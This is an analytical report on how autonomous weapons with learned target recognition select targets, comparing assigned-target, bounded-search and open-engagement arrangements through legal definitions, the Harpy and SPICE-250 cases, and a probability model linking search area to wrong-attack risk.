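# Limiting how autonomous weapons with learned target recognition choose their targets

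## How a weapon selects a target by itself

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The best-known example, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980. More than twenty other countries have since adopted it. Once its crew has switched it on, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires at them without anyone having to approve each shot.

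According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often with a person watching who can call off an attack. The ICRC sees the limits on where these weapons operate and what they attack loosening. Part of the reason is learned target recognition, which uses a model trained on example images or signals instead of hand-written rules or a list of signatures. It could pick out more kinds of object, in more cluttered surroundings, than a ship's gun has to.

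Once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. The ICRC stresses that the user then doesn't know exactly which object the weapon will strike, or when or where. The user therefore has to set limits before activation that exclude anything they want to rule out, unless someone can still stop the weapon afterward.

### The part of selection that people do

In military practice, target selection is the narrowing of many candidate objects to the one that the weapon attacks, although the phrase "selects its own target" suggests a single act of choice. People do a good deal of that narrowing before any weapon is launched. Sari shows this with NATO's joint targeting cycle, in which the alliance's headquarters choose and rank targets and match a response to each.

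The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, sets the first, political limit by approving the sets of targets that staff may work on. Within those sets, staff locate objects of interest, describe them, and assess how much each contributes to the adversary's operations. An object that meets the standard goes on a Candidate Target List. Reviewers then check how accurate and current the intelligence is, and a formal validation determines whether the object is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would fit the rules of engagement. Depending on the result, the object goes on the Joint Target List, a restricted list or a No-Strike List. Commanders rank the approved targets on another list, weigh the likely harm to civilians, and pass the result to the units that will carry out the attacks. The crew must still obtain positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the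 object in front of them is the target that headquarters validated.

All of this describes deliberate targeting, which is for targets that staff know about in time to plan for. Dynamic targeting is for targets that staff identify late or could not locate earlier, and that need an immediate response. Staff apply the same criteria, but faster, less formally and often with less detail about the object.

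An autonomous weapon enters this process near the end, and its work is much closer to dynamic targeting than to deliberate targeting. Sari doubts that any deployed weapon could currently run the whole cycle, because it would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to the wider intelligence picture, and the ability to judge how far to trust a source. No headquarters has automated the full cycle either. Computing power and connections may well improve, but judging sources looks harder, and Sari thinks current machine learning can't do it reliably.

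People set the categories, exclusions and priorities, and the weapon finds an instance. In deliberate targeting, people validate a particular object. When a weapon searches for members of a category, people have approved only the category, and nobody has looked at the vehicle the weapon eventually finds. The word "narrowing" can hide this difference. In Sari's description, the weapon's positive match takes the place of both the validation of that vehicle and the approval to attack it.

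### From search to strike

A crew might send a weapon over open country to find one type of armoured vehicle. The weapon searches within limits that people have set, such as the edges of the area and the time allowed, and collects a stream of sensor readings. Depending on the weapon, the sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The detection stage uses these readings to separate objects from the background and locate them, but does not yet identify them.

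Most problems in later stages begin during classification. The weapon compares each detected object with a target profile, the stored or learned description that an object must match before the weapon treats it as a target. The profile might cover the shape of a type of vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction. Each object receives a score and remains a possible target only if the score reaches a minimum called the confidence threshold. In learned target recognition, the profile consists of whatever patterns training has left in the model's parameters, and nobody can inspect it entry by entry, as an engineer can with a library of signatures.

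If several objects pass, the weapon ranks them by a priority rule and selects one. It then tracks that object, updating its position with each new sensor reading, so that it stays on the same object as both of them move. A final check can compare the latest reading with the profile and the limits once more, and take account of any order to stop. The weapon then either returns to the search or strikes, and a strike can't be called back.

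Real weapons merge or reorder these steps. The Phalanx evaluates threats before it tracks them, and after firing it assesses whether the shots worked. A final check that runs the same model on a closer view of the same object may well repeat an earlier mistake.

Developers can train and test a target-recognition model, then freeze it so that it doesn't keep learning while the weapon is in use. The ICRC regards a weapon whose behaviour changes after activation as potentially indiscriminate by nature, because its user can't predict or explain what it will do. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) object for a related reason to definitions that make such learning essential to autonomy. They argue that nobody could test a system of that kind as the law requires, so the definition would settle the debate about legality in advance.

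### Where the definitions differ

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) uses almost the same wording as the definition that opens this section. It also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they can act without further input. The ICRC likewise defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, and adds that information from sensors triggers the force on the basis of a generalised target profile. Neither definition requires the weapon to use artificial intelligence.

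The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on its own characterisation of them in its final report. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN meeting, and discussions now continue under a two-year mandate to develop an instrument (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The GGE speaks of *lethal* autonomous weapons, lists identifying a target as a function alongside selecting and engaging it, and asks whether the system can do all this "in a way that results in loss of life".

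The word "lethal" may not exclude much. Lundgren and Wood point out that a weapon built only to shoot down missiles can kill people, because debris can fall on a town. The chair's reading strengthens their objection. According to an automatic UN transcript, he told delegates just before the adoption that the text depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to the contrary and not adopted them.

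"Identify" causes a different kind of trouble. Sari finds at least five meanings in the group's records:

- noticing that an object is there at all
- confirming that it is the particular object people chose
- matching it to a profile
- drawing up the profile before launch
- classifying it in law as a military objective

If a definition makes "identify" a separate requirement, a state might argue that a weapon falls outside it because people did the identifying when they wrote the profile. The ICRC (2016) once avoided this problem by counting searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of "select". The chair also closed the gap, to the extent that his understanding is binding. He includes a system that determines which objects to engage within a category set by people, but not one whose targets people have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified.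 The US directive similarly uses the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

The British Ministry of Defence used to define "autonomous" more narrowly, reserving the word for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It has since softened the wording. Sari avoids these disputes by asking, for each weapon, which parts of the selection people do and which parts the system does. That seems the right question for setting limits, since a limit has to apply to one of those parts.

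### Missiles, mines and software that recommends

Whether an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions, selects its own target depends more on the conditions of its release than on its hardware. When a crew fires one at a radar they have already picked out, the missile only refines its aim. It selects a target if its seeker can accept any radar of a given class within a search area. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles among the autonomous weapons that the standard definition covers, while Sari leaves out those fired at a specific radar. Both can be right, since the same missile can be used either way. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radars over an area, clearly selects its own targets.

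Experts disagree more sharply about mines. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a person arms the mine and a sensor reading later triggers it. Sari replies that a mine reacts without selecting anything, since it typically applies no criteria to distinguish targets and doesn't compare candidates. The GGE has largely left mines aside because a separate protocol to the same convention already governs them. One argument for the ICRC's position is that the person who lays a mine doesn't know who or what will set it off, and the same ignorance makes autonomous weapons hard to control.

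Decision-support software is easier, in principle, to distinguish from a weapon that selects its own targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software back to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees. Newer versions learn from data and can pick out tanks or aircraft in live sensor feeds. One example is Project Maven, a US programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Its results go to human analysts, and a person makes at least one decision between the software's output and any use of force. But Sari notes that some automated processes may leave the operator with little to do but confirm. In those cases, the software differs little in practice from a weapon that selects its own targets.

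### Three ways to divide the choice

This report distinguishes three levels of choice that people can hand over to a weapon. With an assigned target, a person picks the particular object before launch and the weapon only finds it again. In a bounded search zone, a person sets the kind of target, the area and the time, and the weapon picks the particular object. In open engagement, the weapon picks objects with only loose limits, or none, on area, time or kind of target.

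A weapon that attacks a target assigned by a person usually falls outside the definitions above. It is still the natural baseline, because a person judges the particular object before the attack, and the other arrangements give up that judgement.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Recognition has four possible outcomes. The weapon can accept a target (a correct hit), reject a target (a miss), accept an object that isn't a target (a false alarm), or reject an object that isn't a target (a correct rejection). A "miss" here means a failure to recognise a target, regardless of where the warhead lands. In the invented example below, a weapon examines 200 objects, of which 20 are vehicles of the intended type.

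| Objects examined | Weapon accepts | Weapon rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 vehicles of the intended type | 18 correct hits | 2 misses |
| 180 other objects | 9 false alarms | 171 correct rejections |

The weapon classifies 189 of the 200 objects correctly, or 94.5%. But 9 of the 27 objects it accepts as targets, a third, are something else. The accuracy a developer quotes is calculated over all 200 objects, so it doesn't measure what share of the attacks would be mistaken. A commander who wants to know that needs the error rate among the 27 accepted objects.

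Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but makes the weapon fail to select more real targets. Suppose that a stricter setting correctly accepts 14 of the 20 vehicles that the users wanted to stop and wrongly accepts 3 other objects. The mistaken share of accepted objects falls to about one in six, but 6 targets are left unselected. A threshold can eliminate both errors only if the scores of targets and non-targets don't overlap.

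The mix of objects matters as much as the setting. If the original weapon were used over ground with 2 intended vehicles instead of 20, and the same 180 other objects, it would make about 2 correct hits and still 9 false alarms on average.

The objects that trigger those false alarms are false targets, meaning objects that are not a lawful or intended target but that the weapon may mistake for one. An attack on a false target is a wrong attack. A false alarm does not always lead to a wrong attack, because the weapon may rank another object higher, the final check may catch the error, or an operator may intervene.

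### What the law adds to a match

The table measures recognition against a label, "vehicle of the intended type". Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, require more than a correct label. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids them to launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to take constant care to spare civilians. This includes target verification, which means doing everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective.

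A target profile works much better for some military objectives than for others. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so an object's type largely determines its status. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to purely civilian service before the strike. The bus looks the same in both uses, so a weapon that matches it perfectly to its profile can still make an unlawful attack.

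## Assigned targets, search zones and open engagement compared

A correct match can still lead to an unlawful attack, so the people who launch an autonomous weapon usually limit more than what it looks for. They can restrict the kind of target, the area, the length of the search and the number of attacks, and set the confidence threshold. They can also mark places the weapon must not attack and set conditions for breaking off an attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts such measures into three groups: controls on the weapon, controls on the environment where people use it, and controls that let people supervise it and intervene.

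Each limit uses something a weapon can measure, such as its distance from a line on a map, as a proxy for something people care about, such as whether a valley is free of civilians. Most failures happen because the proxy doesn't match what people care about.

### What each limit does and how it fails

People limit the kind of target by choosing which profiles to load, and the weapon ignores any object that matches none of them. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes an example he considers very safe, the CAPTOR deep-water mine, which the United States fielded in 1979. It listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Its safety also depended on the absence of civilian objects at that depth and on allied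 submarines knowing where the minefields were.

Guns like the Phalanx lack that kind of separation. Their operators set the speeds and angles of approach that count as a threat, using these as a stand-in for hostility. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that the guns will also destroy a friendly object that fits those settings. Schraagen adds that a more general class of targets raises the risk of false positives, presumably because more harmless objects resemble some member of the class.

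To set an area limit, people draw a boundary, which the weapon compares with an estimate of its own position and perhaps of the object's. If that estimate depends on satellite navigation, jamming can leave the weapon without a position, and false signals can give it a wrong one. A wrong position is worse, because the weapon may apply the boundary correctly and still be kilometres outside it. Makers advertise ways around the problem, and Valpolini (2019), in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*, reproduces one company's claim that its bombs don't need GPS. Even an accurate position doesn't show who has entered the area since someone drew the boundary.

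A time limit is the easiest limit to build into a weapon because it needs only a clock. It fails when the intelligence behind it goes out of date before the time runs out. Suppose a commander allows a six-hour search of a valley because a morning reconnaissance flight found no civilians there. If displaced families arrive after two hours, the weapon can search among them for another four hours without breaking any limit. The intelligence can also go out of date well before launch, since headquarters may validate a target days or weeks before anyone attacks it, as Sari notes.

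Area and time also depend on each other when the target moves. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and has since retired, flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship that can make 30 knots, or about 56 km/h, could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour, and about 9,700 after an hour. Doubling the delay quadruples the area to be searched.

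A munition that destroys itself when it strikes can attack only once, so the number of munitions people launch limits the number of attacks without a separate setting. A weapon that carries several charges needs a counter or a fixed load. The CBU-105, a guided US dispenser, releases 40 submunitions, each of which can select and attack an armoured vehicle. Work reports that US forces used it in Iraq in 2003. A cap on attacks limits the damage a recognition error can do, but it doesn't make the error less likely. It also applies to each weapon separately, unless the weapons share a count.

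People also set the confidence threshold that the weapon applies to each object's score. This limit fails when a high score is a less reliable sign of a target than it was in testing. On unfamiliar ground, a civilian truck may score as high as the tanks did on the test range, and then no plausible threshold separates the two.

Excluded places work like an area limit in reverse. People enter the locations of hospitals, camps or friendly positions, and the weapon should reject any object inside them. To do that, it has to estimate the object's position as well as its own, and keep checking if the object moves. A clinic that opened last week won't be on the list. The limit also doesn't protect people just inside an excluded place if the blast from a permitted attack reaches them. A stricter alternative is to use the weapons only where civilians are absent, which is among the measures SIPRI and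 the ICRC propose, according to the trade outlet Verdict. People then no longer rely on the list being complete, but they have to establish that a whole area is free of civilians, which is much harder than listing the known exceptions.

Abort conditions are the last chance to prevent a wrong attack. Some rely on a person who watches a video feed and can order the weapon to stop, which fails if the link is down or the order arrives too late. Others rely on the weapon's own sensors and can respond only to what those sensors measure. For example, a weapon that aborts only when a radar stops transmitting will continue its attack if a school bus drives past while the radar is still on. Even after aborting, some weapons resume their search and may attack something else.

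### The Harpy

The Harpy is a loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area until it finds a target. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), designed it to destroy air-defence radars. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "fully autonomous and independent", and IAI's website adds that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Nobody has to pick a particular radar, so the Harpy belongs in the bounded search zone category.

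Before launch, people program the Harpy with the area where it will circle and a library of signals from hostile air-defence systems. The weapon is launched from a canister on a vehicle or ship, flies to the area and searches for radar emissions. It compares each one with the library and, if it finds a match, dives at the source. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off its dive and resumes circling.

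Nearly all of this rests on IAI's own statements. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, compiled public information on 24 such weapons and warn that they have neither used the weapons nor watched any tests. Accounts differ even on basic facts. Watts and Bode describe a search for prespecified radio frequencies, while Sari describes a comparison with stored signatures. Matching a signature would presumably narrow the choice of targets more than matching a frequency, since different radars can share a frequency. IAI advertises an endurance of nine hours, while an article that Sari quotes gives two and a half hours of searching, perhaps because they refer to different versions.

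The Harpy has an unusually favourable kind of target because it recognises a radar by its emission, and in Sari's analysis that emission also defines the category people have approved. The weapon does not have to judge whether a blurry shape is a launcher or a lorry. It also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it has little time to lose track of one object and pick up another. However, an emission gives no information about the people near the antenna. If both sides operate the same model of radar, identifying the model may not establish whose radar it is.

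The abort rule is also narrow. The radar's crew can stop an attack by switching the radar off, but the brochure mentions no response to changes around the target, such as a family walking past. The rule does serve the weapon's military purpose, because a crew that keeps its radar off to avoid attack can't use it to direct air defences.

### The SPICE-250

Rafael, another Israeli manufacturer, makes the SPICE-250, a winged bomb with a 75-kilogram warhead and a range of up to 100 kilometres. According to C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), the bomb navigates by comparing stored terrain data with live pictures from its camera to correct its position without GPS. It recognises targets separately, using 3D models of the target type and deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) to distinguish moving ground targets from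 other vehicles and from the terrain. Rafael says that the bomb can separate a convoy of interest from vehicles it has learned to ignore.

In normal use, the pilot selects the type of target during flight and assigns each bomb a particular target, which the bomb finds again as it approaches. According to Rafael, a two-way data link allows someone to abort the attack or redirect the bomb until a few seconds before impact. This fits the assigned-target arrangement, although the assignment may not always come from a pilot. Defense Advancement's *Rafael Extends SPICE 250 Air-to-surface Munition Range with New Turbojet Engine* reports that, for a newer version with a jet engine, automated mission planning can also define the type of target, its location and the characteristics of the strike. If a person only accepts what the planning software proposes, describing the target as "assigned by a person"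 overstates the human judgement involved.

In 2019, C4ISRNET asked Rafael whether the bomb would select a secondary target if it couldn't find its assigned one. Gideon Weiss, a marketing manager at the company, said this depended on "user-defined policies and rules of engagement". Users also decide when and where to use the weapon and how to define recognition probabilities. Rafael also said that automatic selection of a secondary target might be added in a later upgrade if enough customers wanted it. This doesn't fit neatly with describing the choice as the user's, and neither statement establishes that any air force has allowed such attacks.

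In a thought experiment, Sari considers a wider use, in which a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and attacks. No source documents the SPICE-250 itself doing this. Unlike the Harpy, the weapon would rely on learned visual features as a proxy for military status, and it would have to track the chosen vehicle from detection to impact. Recognition or tracking could fail even if every limit on the weapon's use were observed.

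Weiss told C4ISRNET that flight tests had "proven the robustness" of the recognition system, but the claim is hard to assess because the article gives no hit rate, false-alarm rate or description of the test terrain. He also said that recognition becomes more robust as the training data better represent the real target, and that updates must keep pace with changes in the enemy's appearance. Both points seem right, but each update changes the target profile, so earlier test results may not hold for the new one.

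### The three arrangements side by side

| | Assigned target | Bounded search zone | Open engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the object | A person | The weapon, within a kind of target, area and time that people set | The weapon, with loose limits or none |
| What people must know before launch | Which object to attack, its approximate location and its military status | That this kind of object is a lawful target, and who and what else is likely to be in the zone during the search | Ideally the same for every place the weapon might reach, which is rarely possible |
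| What may change before impact | The object's position, its use and the people near it | Also everything else in the zone, including whether any real target is still there | Also the wider situation, such as where the front line runs |
| Which targets the weapon can reach | Objects that someone has already located | Objects that people expect in the zone but can't locate, or that appear only briefly | Also objects that nobody expected, in places that nobody surveyed |
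| Typical error | A person chose wrongly or on old information, or the weapon locks on to a neighbouring object | The weapon accepts a false target inside the zone | The weapon accepts a false target in surroundings that nobody considered |

The Harpy normally belongs in the middle column and the SPICE-250 in the first. No weapon described here clearly belongs in the third. The wording of IAI's sales brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) comes closest, advertising automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types", but it doesn't show what limits the weapon's users set.

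Some weapons, such as the CBU-105, fall between these categories. Its submunitions choose individual vehicles, but a person has already selected the group of vehicles they fall on. US policy therefore treats the weapon as semi-autonomous, which seems reasonable if the group is compact and contains nothing else. If civilian cars are mixed in with the tanks, the person's choice of the group does little to protect the cars.

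The first column also contains errors, which can be serious. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human operators made most of those misidentifications. Anyone comparing the arrangements should therefore compare a weapon's mistakes with those people make under similar pressure. But the comparison has to cover the same targets and surroundings, so a low error rate against radars wouldn't support using a weapon to search for pickup trucks.

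### The military case for wider discretion

A weapon that needs an assigned target is no use against an object that nobody can find in time. After the 1991 Gulf War, US developers built the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt ballistic-missile launchers whose crews hid, fired and quickly drove away. According to Work, it could fly out about 110 kilometres and then search a box of about 160 square kilometres. Its operators needed to know only which box the missile launcher was in. IAI makes a similar argument for the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy with a camera as well as a radar seeker. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021) quotes a company statement about targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. Such a target may vanish before an operator on the ground can find it and launch a weapon at it, whereas a munition already overhead can attack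 within seconds.

Another reason is that an operator who must approve every attack needs a working communication link, which is an obvious target for enemy jamming. If the link fails, the weapon must either abort the attack or continue without the operator. A commander whose weapons always abort may lose the use of them in the battles where jamming is heaviest. A link also costs money and creates new vulnerabilities, which is why Work describes it as an imperfect remedy for the problems of LOCAAS.

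Speed can also make it impractical for people to approve each attack. The United States introduced automatic modes for its Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems because a large raid could overwhelm their operators. The CBU-105's submunitions attack within seconds of release, and Work calculates that approving each attack separately would take 40 operators. He argues that requiring live supervision of every weapon could push commanders toward less precise, unguided weapons and so harm more civilians. In the Second World War, half of the bombs that US aircraft dropped on Germany landed more than a kilometre from their targets, whereas guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average.

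Work also expects better recognition to reduce mistaken attacks. He cites the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship whose overloaded commanders shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. He suggests that better automated processing of the ship's data might have prevented it. A machine doesn't panic or tire, so it could be more consistent than a frightened crew.

These arguments support different amounts of discretion. The *Vincennes* crew needed better information, which software can provide without selecting any target. A person had chosen the group that the 40 submunitions fell on, so the need for speed there supports automating the last few seconds of an attack more than it supports a long search. A jammed link rules out live supervision, but limits on area and time can still work if the weapon can determine its position. The elusive launcher is the best case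 for letting a weapon pick the object, and a bounded search zone already allows that. An argument for open engagement would also have to show that fighting sometimes moves too fast for anyone to draw a sensible zone. That may be true, but in those conditions nobody would know who is in the area either.

### The case against

LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders worried that the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. Work presents this as evidence that the US military can restrain itself. The decision is also good evidence against wide limits, because the Pentagon wanted the weapon and had its test results. It doesn't provide a measured error rate, though, and a supporter of wide limits could reply that modern recognition would do better. Even so, better recognition lowers only one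 part of the wrong-attack rate, and a larger area still brings more false targets into view.

Work says that American weapons with autonomous functions have been effective, reliable and safe for eight decades. But he also says the US military has pursued autonomous weapons only for "rigidly prescribed situations", with a specific class of targets and a restricted search. That record supports using them within such limits, but it is little evidence of how the same weapons would perform without them.

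Autonomous weapons are also moving into more complex surroundings. Kayser, who wrote for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, notes that earlier systems mostly operated at sea or in the air, where the background is simpler and there are fewer objects to confuse. A loitering munition that attacks targets on land may strike at an uncertain time and place, with many civilians around. Manufacturers and armies seem to recognise this, since many current models reportedly require an operator to approve the strike. Schraagen warns that AI that performs well in peacetime tests may not cope with war, where conditions change, partly because the enemy tries to change them. He offers this as a reason not to panic about killer robots, but it is an equally good reason to limit the area they search.

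Wider discretion also weakens the connection between a decision and its result. In their joint study, SIPRI and the ICRC (2020) are concerned that this makes consequences harder to predict, for commanders as well as lawyers. If a commander sends a weapon against one vehicle, someone can later ask whether that vehicle was a sensible choice. But if the weapon could have attacked any of several hundred objects over nine hours, the commander may have had no particular object in mind. *Target profiles* (Article 36, 2020) concludes that the law should require users to control the time, duration and location of use for every system, and should ban some systems, including those that target people.

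On the evidence so far, the case for wider discretion is good where a target is elusive, its profile is distinctive and few civilians are nearby. An air-defence radar in open country can meet all three conditions, while a type of truck in a town meets only the first. The truck is no easier to recognise when the military need is urgent, and that need may be just as urgent in the town.

### How one weapon moves along the scale

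The three arrangements lie on a continuum, and a weapon can move between them without changes to its airframe or warhead. IAI sells the Mini Harpy with an operator in the loop or, it says, with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option". Watts and Bode cite a report that it attacks autonomously when it homes on radar emissions but needs human guidance when it uses its camera against objects that emit nothing. That division would make sense, because a radar signal is much easier to recognise. The newer brochure appears to go further, advertising automatic engagement of "all types" of target. The software may have changed, or only the marketing. Kayser warns that some companies use "autonomy" as a selling point while others play it down.

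Watts and Bode report that an operator can designate a target for the Harpy NG, a later version of the Harpy, which makes it an assigned-target weapon when used this way. The user can also decide in advance whether it ditches in a designated area or attacks a secondary target if it doesn't find the first. If the user has named the secondary target, a person still picks both objects. If a future setting allowed it to attack "any similar radar nearby", the weapon would be searching a zone, and the change might take only one line in a mission file.

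A change in policy can widen a weapon's choice of targets, just as a software update can. An air force that allowed the SPICE-250 to attack only its assigned target could later permit substitutes of the same type, if the software supports it, and then substitutes of other types. Each step might look small to the people approving it. Kayser expects weapons to become autonomous gradually in this way, rather than at a single moment.

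The scale also has more than one dimension. CAPTOR could wait for a long time but posed little danger to civilians because its target was so specific and its surroundings so empty. A weapon with a ten-minute limit could be far more dangerous in a crowded street. Loosening one limit may be acceptable if people tighten another, but this doesn't always work. For example, a shorter search doesn't correct a target profile that matches ambulances.

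This makes restrictions difficult for outsiders to check. Watts and Bode caution that a weapon may have autonomous functions that its users have never fielded, and that the rules of engagement are uncertain. An inspector could examine a SPICE-250 and confirm that it can recognise vehicles, but would need the software settings and the user's orders for that mission to find out whether it is allowed to choose one as a target.

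## How wrong attacks grow with the area searched

The Pentagon's leaders feared that LOCAAS would make more unintended attacks as its search area grew. Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology in Ohio worked out how fast that risk should grow. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, traces their theory to a 1998 paper by David Jacques and Robert Leblanc. Jacques and Leblanc objected that the usual measure of a munition, the chance that one shot destroys its target, ignored the difficulty of finding that target across tens of square kilometres. Jacques had managed a programme to demonstrate a weapon of this kind, of which Schulz (2003), in *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory*, gives LOCAAS as an example.

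In the simplest version of the model, one weapon with one warhead sweeps a zone without covering any ground twice and attacks the first object it accepts as a target. The zone contains one real target, equally likely to be anywhere in it, and randomly scattered false targets. The sweep ends with an attack on the real target, a wrong attack, or no attack.

### The wrong-attack rate

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, calculates the wrong-attack rate, written here as r, by multiplying the number of false targets per square kilometre by the chance that the weapon accepts one as real.

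The rate of accepted false targets per square kilometre is the sum of the rates for each kind of object. A farming district might have one lorry and 0.03 excavators per square kilometre. If the weapon would accept 0.2% of the lorries and 10% of the excavators, the lorries add 0.002 to the rate and the excavators add 0.003, even though excavators are over thirty times rarer. The total is 0.005, or one accepted false target per 200 square kilometres on average.

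r depends on the place as well as the weapon, so a manufacturer can't quote it for the weapon alone. Jacques expects r to be much lower when a weapon is searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than when it is searching for a command van near a highway junction. He reports that earlier analyses found r to be the most critical factor in whether such weapons succeed, since a weapon that attacks a false target is also wasted.

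The rate doesn't measure civilian harm directly. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) counts non-combatants, decoys and objects of little strategic value all as false targets, so an attack on a plywood decoy counts the same as an attack on a full bus. The model also leaves out bystanders near the real target.

### From the rate to the odds

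The researchers assume that false targets follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a known average rate. Knowing where one false target is therefore gives no information about where the others are. In the simplest case, their average density is also the same everywhere.

If we divide a searched area a into n small patches, each patch has a chance of about ra/n of containing a false target that the weapon accepts. The chance of searching them all without a wrong attack is then (1 − ra/n)^n. This approaches e^(−ra) as the patches shrink, where e is about 2.718.

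Now suppose the weapon will reach the real target after searching an area a. It gets there only if it hasn't already attacked a false target, which has a chance of e^(−ra). The target is equally likely to lie early or late in the sweep, so the next step is to average e^(−ra) over every value of a from zero to the whole zone, A. That average is (1 − e^(−rA))/(rA). The weapon must then recognise the target, which it does with chance p:

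**Attack on the real target:** p(1 − e^(−rA))/(rA)

The weapon attacks nothing if it fails to recognise the real target, with chance 1 − p, and also accepts no false target anywhere in the zone:

**No attack:** (1 − p)e^(−rA)

Whatever probability remains is the chance of a wrong attack:

**Wrong attack:** 1 − p(1 − e^(−rA))/(rA) − (1 − p)e^(−rA)

Jacques derives the average in the first formula. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives the full set of formulas. In it, the area is the width of the strip the sensor covers, times the weapon's speed, times the duration of the search, so a time limit in this model is also an area limit. A weapon flying at 100 km/h with a sensor strip one kilometre wide searches 100 square kilometres every hour.

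### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the weapon recognises the real target 90% of the time and r is 0.005 per square kilometre, as in the farming district. Both numbers are hypothetical.

| Area searched | Attack on the real target | No attack | Wrong attack | Wrong attack if the zone holds no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 90% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 km² | 86% | 9% | 5% | 10% |
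| 200 km² | 57% | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 km² | 18% | under 0.1% | 82% | 99% |

The first row resembles an assigned target, where the weapon looks for a known object close to a known position. The next two could be a small and a large bounded search zone. The last is closer to open engagement, although that might have no outer boundary. The table uses the same r for every row, which probably makes open engagement look safer than it is, since looser limits on the kind of target would raise r.

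The weapon recognises objects equally well in every row, but in a larger zone it meets more false targets before it reaches the real one. The risk of a wrong attack grows almost in proportion to the area while the area is small, so going from 1 to 20 square kilometres multiplies the risk by about 19. The growth slows in larger areas only because the weapon has a single warhead. If it could keep attacking, it would attack an average of five false targets in 1,000 square kilometres.

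The area and the rate appear in the formulas only as a product, rA. If the zone is ten times larger, recognition must therefore improve enough to make the rate ten times lower to keep the same odds. To hold wrong attacks to about 5% in 1,000 square kilometres, the weapon could accept only about one false target per 10,000 square kilometres.

### Empty zones and crowded ones

If the zone holds no target, the weapon keeps looking until it accepts a false target or has searched the whole zone, so its chance of a wrong attack is 1 − e^(−rA). In the two smaller zones of the example, this is nearly double the risk in a zone that holds a target. A higher chance of recognising real targets doesn't reduce the risk when the zone has none.

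If the target vehicle drives out of the zone after launch, the fifth column of the table applies instead of the fourth. If there is an even chance that the target is still in a 200-square-kilometre zone, the chance of a wrong attack is about 51%. Jacques accounts for an uncertain target by multiplying the weapon's chance of success by the chance that the target is in the zone. A commander deciding whether to launch also needs to know the chance of a wrong attack if the target is absent, because the weapon can still attack something else.

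Supporters of wider discretion can point to the opposite case, a zone with many lawful targets, where the weapon will probably find a real target before it mistakes something else for one. Kish and colleagues also give formulas for real targets scattered at random with an average density b. In that case, the chance of a wrong attack never exceeds r/(r + pb), however large the zone. With the invented rates above and one real target per ten square kilometres, that limit is about 5%, so a large zone might be no more dangerous than the 20-square-kilometre zone in the table.

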